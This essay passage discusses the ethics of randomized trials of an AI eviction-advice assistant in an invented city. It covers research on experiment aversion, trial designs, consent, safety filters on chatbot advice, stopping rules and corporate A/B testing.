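Many people outside legal aid also seem to dislike randomized trials. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections. One group read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and another that the director put them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. Participants rated the badges 3.93 out of 5 for appropriateness and the posters 4.35, but the experiment 2.74.

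In four of the studies, the researchers also coded participants' comments. Of those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy made this complaint, although nothing suggested that anyone had asked those patients either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubt that people object to experimenting as such. Suppose 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each a problem for 30%, but a lottery between them is a problem for 60%. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared the experiments with each person's less favoured policy, which they had to estimate because participants in the original studies had rated only one policy each. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating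 was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less favoured policy. They set aside the two remaining scenarios, including the hospital one, because they thought the descriptions made the experimenter look worse. In the hospital scenario, a director who knows of both badges and posters but gives each patient only one seems to be holding back a safeguard.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, concluded that experiment aversion is real. In 2023 Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated an original study and found the effect again, but it largely disappeared in six variations, so they concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the variations changed so many things at once that little can be learned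 from their null results. Some people clearly object to some experiments, but how common this is outside the studies' scenarios remains unsettled.

Even widespread dislike of a trial would not show that it is wrong. MacKay considers the argument that giving everyone the same policy respects equality better. Suppose that policies A and B look equally good beforehand, but A would bring people a benefit of 8 and B a benefit of 6. A trial would give half the people A and the other half B. Giving everyone B instead would leave half of them worse off and nobody better off, and the government would not learn that A is better.

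The dislike still has practical effects. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce a programme on a large scale, despite its uncertain effects, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes Meyer and colleagues' warning that policymakers who expect objections may test in secret. The invented city should instead announce the trial, explain what each arm receives and say why nobody yet knows which is better.

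### Designs in which fewer people go without

Several designs avoid a group that never gets the help, but each gives up some information.

| Design | What people receive | What the trial loses |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Everyone gets the help, half of them later | Any comparison after the wait ends |
| Staggered introduction | Places get the help in random order | Long-term effects, and precision if there are few places |
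| Randomized encouragement | Everyone may use the help, and a random half get a reminder | Precision, and any result for people whom the reminder doesn't sway |
| Better against ordinary help | Everyone gets something, and a random half get more | Whether the ordinary help does any good |

A waiting list suits career advice, which is still useful three months later. It would be cruel in an eviction case, because the deadline would pass while the tenant waited. People on a waiting list may also put off acting because they know help is coming, which would make the help look more effective than it is.

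Mexico staggered the introduction of Progresa, which paid poor mothers whose children attended school. The government randomly chose 314 of 495 rural communities to start in 1998, and the other 181 joined in late 2000, so researchers had about two years to compare the two groups. The invented city could introduce the assistant one courthouse at a time, but it would need a genuine reason for the delay, such as the time lawyers need to check each court's rules.

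Encouragement, which the Bob Emploi trial used, is the gentlest of the four. If a reminder raised use of the assistant by 27 percentage points, as the encouragement did there, and using it made tenants 10 percentage points more likely to answer the court in time, the city would need about 5,400 tenants per arm instead of 385. Encouragement is still the best choice if the assistant is already public, because the city can't withhold it.

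The city's own plan is better compared with ordinary help, because every tenant receives the letter. This comparison suits the city's decision and leaves no tenant without help.

### Consent, referral and urgent cases

Consent alone does not make a trial fair. MacKay argues that people often misunderstand research and misjudge whether taking part is good for them. They may also have little freedom to refuse. Households that declined to join the Homebase trial could not get the programme's help while it was enrolling people, and a family about to lose its home would be reluctant to turn down an even chance of getting that help. A household that refuses should keep whatever chance of help it would have had without the trial.

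Consent isn't always necessary either. Some ethicists accept trials without it when the risk is low or when the institution could change its policy without asking anyone. In the invented city, asking for consent before the draw would leave out tenants who don't open their post, who may need help most. The city can instead have an ethics committee approve the lottery, then ask tenants for consent to be interviewed and to have their conversations with the assistant read. Tenants who refuse one or both should still be able to use the assistant.

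Informed consent to the help itself also depends on research. Some law school clinics told Greiner and Pattanayak that a lottery would stop them from choosing the cases that teach students most. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that such a clinic should consider telling clients if its help has not been shown to improve their chances and may slow their case, which it can do only if it knows the evidence. The city should tell tenants that it does not yet know whether the assistant helps them keep their homes.

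Staff should remove urgent cases from the trial before the draw. Greiner and Pattanayak stress that a provider may screen cases on any grounds, as long as it does so before randomization and enough cases remain. The city could send a tenant straight to a lawyer if the hearing is less than three days away or the court papers mention violence. If staff removed urgent cases after seeing which arm they were in, the arms would no longer be alike. The trial's results will not apply to the tenants removed, but this is acceptable.

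Sometimes the research itself endangers people, even when a lottery would be fair. In the abandoned asylum study, help was scarce and a draw would have been fair, but following up on the people turned away could have led to their deportation. No benefit to future applicants would have justified that risk. A field test of AI advice on eviction carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because a tenant might tell the assistant about a lodger the lease forbids. Before the test starts, the city should find out whether a landlord's lawyer could demand the conversations. It should also delete whatever it doesn't need.

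### Filters and stopping rules

The UK trial of personal advice shows how to protect the people who do receive AI help. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution, and explained where to find mental health support. They also used a small language model to check every message before the participant saw it. They had trained this model on examples of safe and harmful advice graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. It blocked any message it classified as harmful and had the chatbot write another.

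The researchers later read the blocked messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written was potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, this advice would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Instructing the chatbot to put safety first made no detectable difference to how often it produced such advice.

At a rate of 0.09%, almost 1% of participants would have seen at least one harmful message in a single 20-minute conversation. The true rate may be higher, since nobody counted the harmful messages that the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate in tests that left out borderline cases. The filter also became part of the help being tested, so a city that used one in its trial would have to keep it afterwards.

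The trial also needs a rule for stopping early. MacKay notes that doctors must end a medical trial once the evidence convinces experts that one treatment is better, and a government's duty to its residents has a similar effect. But early leads are often due to chance. If the city tested for a difference at five evenly spaced points, each at the usual 5% level, an assistant with no effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 14% of the time.

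The usual remedy is an independent committee that follows rules written beforehand. It sees the results for each arm, but the city and the developer do not. Suppose the committee looks once, when half of the planned 1,560 tenants per arm have passed their deadline. It might recommend stopping for benefit only if timely answers are at least 8 percentage points higher with the assistant, a gap that luck alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials. It might recommend stopping for harm if they are at least 5 points lower, which would happen by chance about one time in 40 with a harmless assistant. The threshold for benefit is stricter because a rise in timely answers does not prove that the assistant saves homes, whereas a fall would be a clear sign that something is wrong. If the assistant really lowered timely answers by 5 points, this check would catch it only about half the time,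 so the committee also needs reports of individual dangerous errors.

Another approach is to shift the odds of assignment towards whichever arm is doing better, so that fewer people get the worse help. *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2018) discusses the ethics of such designs in medicine. These designs would do little for tenants facing eviction, because the city can take up to 180 days from the start of a case to learn whether the tenant kept their home, and by then it may have assigned most of the tenants.

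### When companies vary advice without saying so

Technology companies routinely show different users different versions of a product at random, a practice called A/B testing. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that when researchers run such tests on social media platforms, users are not asked for consent and rarely know about the test. A chatbot company could test two styles of legal or medical advice in the same way.

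Meyer and colleagues give the best reason for allowing such tests, which is that intuitions about what helps people can be wrong. The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages, and faced public criticism when this became known. The students without the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, nobody would have complained and the students would have attempted fewer problems. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer objects to leaving such choices to the intuition of whoever is chief executive.

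This argument covers only tests in which every version would be acceptable on its own. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, the dating site OkCupid ran an experiment in which it lied to customers about how well they matched a potential date. That would have been wrong even without randomization. The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a Harvard centre for health law and bioethics, accepts that people are often unreasonable about A/B tests, but says this doesn't entitle companies to skip ethical review or to avoid telling participants afterwards.

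A company's duties to its users should depend on what is at stake. If it is testing the colour of a button, a line in the terms of service is probably enough. If it is testing whether a more confident tone makes people follow advice about eviction or chest pain, it should tell users that versions differ and have outsiders review the test beforehand. It should also judge the versions by more than users' ratings, which could favour the more flattering one. It should record which version each user received so that, if one turns out to give the wrong court deadline, it can warn the people who saw it while they still have time to act.
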